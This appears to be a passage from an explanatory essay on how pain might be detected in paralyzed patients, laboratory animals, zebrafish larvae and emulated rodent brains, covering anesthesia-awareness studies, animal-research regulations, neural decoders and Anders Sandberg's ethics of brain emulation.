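In the 2017 study, patients could report pain with a second squeeze. Five of the 12 responders did, which is 42% of responders and 1.9% of all 260 patients. With only 12 responders, the true share among responders could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 72%.

The first squeeze shows only that the patient heard and understood the command and could act on it. The seven who did not squeeze again may have felt no pain, or may have lost consciousness before the second question. Most of the patients who never squeezed were probably unconscious, but some may have been dreaming, or awake and too confused to follow an instruction.

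Doctors can also look for signs that don't need skeletal muscles, such as a racing heart. In the 2017 study, half of the responders showed signs of this kind of stress response, compared with 2.4% of the others. About six patients in each group showed these signs. An anesthetist who relied on them alone would have missed half of the responders, and half of the patients this identified would have been non-responders. The simulated rats and mice have no heart or blood vessels, so an examiner could only look for this response by reading the relevant neurons in the brain model.

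Paralysis also removes the movements that might warn the anesthetist. In *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask*, a study of awareness during surgery, patients who received a blocking drug had 4.64 times the odds of being aware, though the estimate is rough (confidence interval 1.19 to 18.04). The drug does not wake patients, but those it paralyzes may not get the extra anesthetic that stirring would prompt.

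### Rules for paralyzed animals

Laboratory animals can't squeeze a hand on command, so regulators rely on anesthesia. According to eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, the online text of the US regulation as of July 2026, procedures that may cause more than slight or momentary pain must not use paralytics without anesthesia. The same paragraph lets researchers withhold painkillers or anesthetics for scientific reasons if they justify this in writing, and an animal that can move can then at least show when the pain becomes severe. The ban on using paralytics without anesthesia has no such exception.

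The European rule is broader, as *Chapter III Procedures* of the European Union's 2010 directive on laboratory animals covers any drug that stops or restricts an animal's "showing pain". Researchers may give such a drug only with adequate anesthesia or pain relief, and they must justify its use and describe the anesthetic or analgesic regimen. In Britain, *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* also requires both the researcher's personal licence and the project licence to expressly permit the drug's use.

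The US regulation does not cover the rats and mice that most laboratories breed for research, but federally funded laboratories also follow a Public Health Service policy. According to Merck Veterinary Manual's *Regulatory requirements regarding use of laboratory animals*, that policy relies on the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, last revised in 2011. The National Academies are preparing a new edition, and their *Update of the Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* lists the committee as still "in formation".

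SUNY Upstate Medical University tells researchers to wait until the animal no longer responds to a toe pinch before paralyzing it. They can establish the anesthetic dose beforehand by trying the same procedure on animals that can move. During the experiment, they should let the paralysis wear off from time to time, where the study allows, to check the depth of anesthesia again. These checks rely on animals that can move because a paralyzed animal lies still whether or not the anesthetic is working.

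The University of Louisville adds that a paralytic must never be the only drug used for euthanasia. The animal would suffocate while conscious, but to an observer it would seem to die peacefully. UCLA cites a 1996 editorial, "The benefit of the doubt goes to the animal," whose title summarizes the reasoning behind such policies.

UBC, a Canadian university, allows exceptions case by case, for example for decerebrate animals, in which surgeons have disconnected or removed the upper parts of the brain. The university presumably assumes that such animals can still have reflexes but cannot feel pain.

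### Swimming signals from a paralyzed fish

Neuroscientists often need an animal to keep still under a microscope while they study how its brain controls movement. In 2012 Misha Ahrens, Ruben Portugues and colleagues published a way to do this with larval zebrafish, which are a few millimeters long and nearly transparent. They paralyzed the larvae and recorded from the motor nerves in the tail. These nerves kept firing in the rhythm of swimming.

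The experiment worked as a loop:

1. A drug blocked the connection between nerve and muscle, so the tail stayed still.
2. Electrodes on the tail picked up bursts of activity in the motor nerves.
3. A computer measured the strength of each burst.
4. The computer moved a striped pattern beneath the fish as if the fish had swum.

The speed of the pattern can be written as

v = d − g × P

where d is a steady forward drift that encourages the fish to swim, P is the strength of the nerve signal, and g is the gain, or how far a given signal carries the fish. Suppose d is 2 millimeters per second, P is 10 units and g is 1. The pattern then moves at 2 − 10 = −8 millimeters per second, which looks to the fish like swimming forward. If the experimenter halves the gain, the same signal produces only 2 − 5 = −3, and the fish would have to double its signal to 20 units to return to −8.

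The real larvae did compensate in this direction, sending stronger signals when the gain was low and weaker ones when it was high. Their nerve activity therefore showed whether they were trying to swim, how hard they were trying, and that they adjusted their effort to the result.

With an electrode on each side of the tail, researchers can also estimate turning:

turn = (R − L) / (R + L)

Bursts of 60 units on the right and 40 on the left give 0.2, a mild turn to the right. A live larva escapes by bending sharply to one side before it swims away, so an attempted escape should produce one very large burst on that side. But this burst would show only an attempted escape, which a harmless tap might trigger as well as a burn.

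The reading is reliable because a fish's tail is simple. Each burst of nerve activity corresponds to one tail beat, and researchers can compare the rhythm with that of freely swimming larvae. Some differences remain, since a paralyzed fish does not feel its tail move and may adjust its signals. The larvae are also awake, because an anesthetic would quiet the neurons under study. The European rule would therefore be an obstacle to burning a larva to test whether it tries to escape.

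### Facial motor neurons without a face

An emulated rat in the virtual rodent's body resembles the paralyzed larva. Its facial motor neurons might fire in the pattern that narrows the eyes and flattens the cheeks, two of the facial action units on the rat grimace scale, while the rendered face stayed the same. An examiner could look for that pattern in the neurons, but only if the emulation included them.

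| Sign | Motor neurons to read | Part the emulation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grimace | Facial nucleus | Brainstem |
| Paw guarding or limping with a hind leg | Lower spinal cord | Spinal cord and its connections to the brain |
| Tensed belly or writhing | Middle and lower spinal cord | Spinal cord and its connections to the brain |

The last row is the most useful because an emulated spinal cord could still send commands to contract abdominal muscles, which no simulated rodent has. A researcher with an emulation of only the cortex could try to infer the commands from motor cortex activity, but would miss reflexes and any facial movements that begin in the brainstem.

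Researchers could build a decoder, a program that converts firing rates into a grimace score, by recording from the facial muscles or nerves of live rats while trained coders score their faces. Suppose the neurons that close the eyes fire 5 times a second when the eye score is 0 and 25 times a second when it is 2. A rate of 15 would then mean a score of 1. If the emulation's connections were slightly too strong and its neurons fired 15 times a second at rest, the decoder would indicate a moderate grimace before any injury. Researchers should therefore compare the emulation with its own baseline, as they do with live rats.

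A decoder fitted to the emulation is riskier. A flexible network can learn to produce a pained face from almost any activity, as with the fly that walked on a worm's nervous system. Its output would therefore be open to the same gaming objection as a copied limp. Fitting the decoder to live rats and freezing it before applying it to the emulation would be safer. The shuffled-wiring control suggested for Eon's fly would also help.

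Decoders can also miss things, as operating-room brain monitors do. These monitors turn electrical activity from the scalp into a number from 0 to 100, and anesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60. In the 2017 study, the average before intubation was 54 for patients who later responded and 42 for the rest, but the values varied widely within each group. If both groups followed bell curves, a randomly chosen responder would have had a higher reading than a randomly chosen non-responder only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017), in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia*, found that patients could respond on purpose even when their brain waves showed a pattern typical of anesthesia.

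Even a correctly decoded grimace might come from the brainstem alone. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren reported that decerebrate rats still gaped when they tasted something bitter, so the brainstem can produce a disgusted face without the upper brain. An emulated brainstem might do the same. If a simulated rat's facial neurons signaled a grimace, researchers would need to check whether the rest of the brain model was involved, for example by silencing the insula.

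### Sandberg's argument for emulated animals

Researchers might have to decide how to treat an emulated animal before they know whether it can suffer. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes his rule that researchers should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, a laboratory would need as good a reason to pinch an emulated rat's tail as to pinch a live rat's.

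The argument depends on how closely the emulation copies the original. In a passage quoted in Cision's *Can software suffer?*, Sandberg defines an emulation as having essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain. If that structure produces pain in a rat, it might do so in a computer. Under the rule, an emulated worm also gets no more protection than a live worm.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) discusses Eric Mandelbaum's objection that experience may depend on the particular material of neurons. If it does, a perfect silicon copy of a rat's brain activity would feel nothing, and Sandberg's rule would protect something that cannot be harmed. The case for caution is stronger for a paralyzed rat, because it has the same kind of brain as a rat that can move.

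Sandberg could reply that the objection might be right, but nobody knows whether it is. Researchers who treat an unfeeling program gently lose some time and perhaps some data, while those who treat a feeling one as a mere program may cause severe pain, possibly in thousands of copies. This reply works well when precautions take little time or effort, but less well when caution leads researchers to use live animals instead.

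Suppose an emulation study would replace an experiment on 50 live rats, but would need 1,000 runs, each involving the same injury. If the chance that the emulation feels pain is p, and each run counts as much as one rat, the expected number of suffering rats is 1,000 × p, so the emulation is the better choice only if p is below 5%. It is also unclear whether identical runs count separately. Sandberg said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that the ability to copy, stop and restore emulations "confuses many ethical systems".

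Sandberg also suggests ways to avoid the problem, such as giving emulations virtual painkillers or leaving out the parts of the brain that produce pain. A modeler could silence the pain pathways without the side effects that drugs have in live animals, which would suit a study of vision or navigation. A study of pain would need those pathways active, and under Sandberg's rule the researchers would have to justify it as they would an experiment on live rats.
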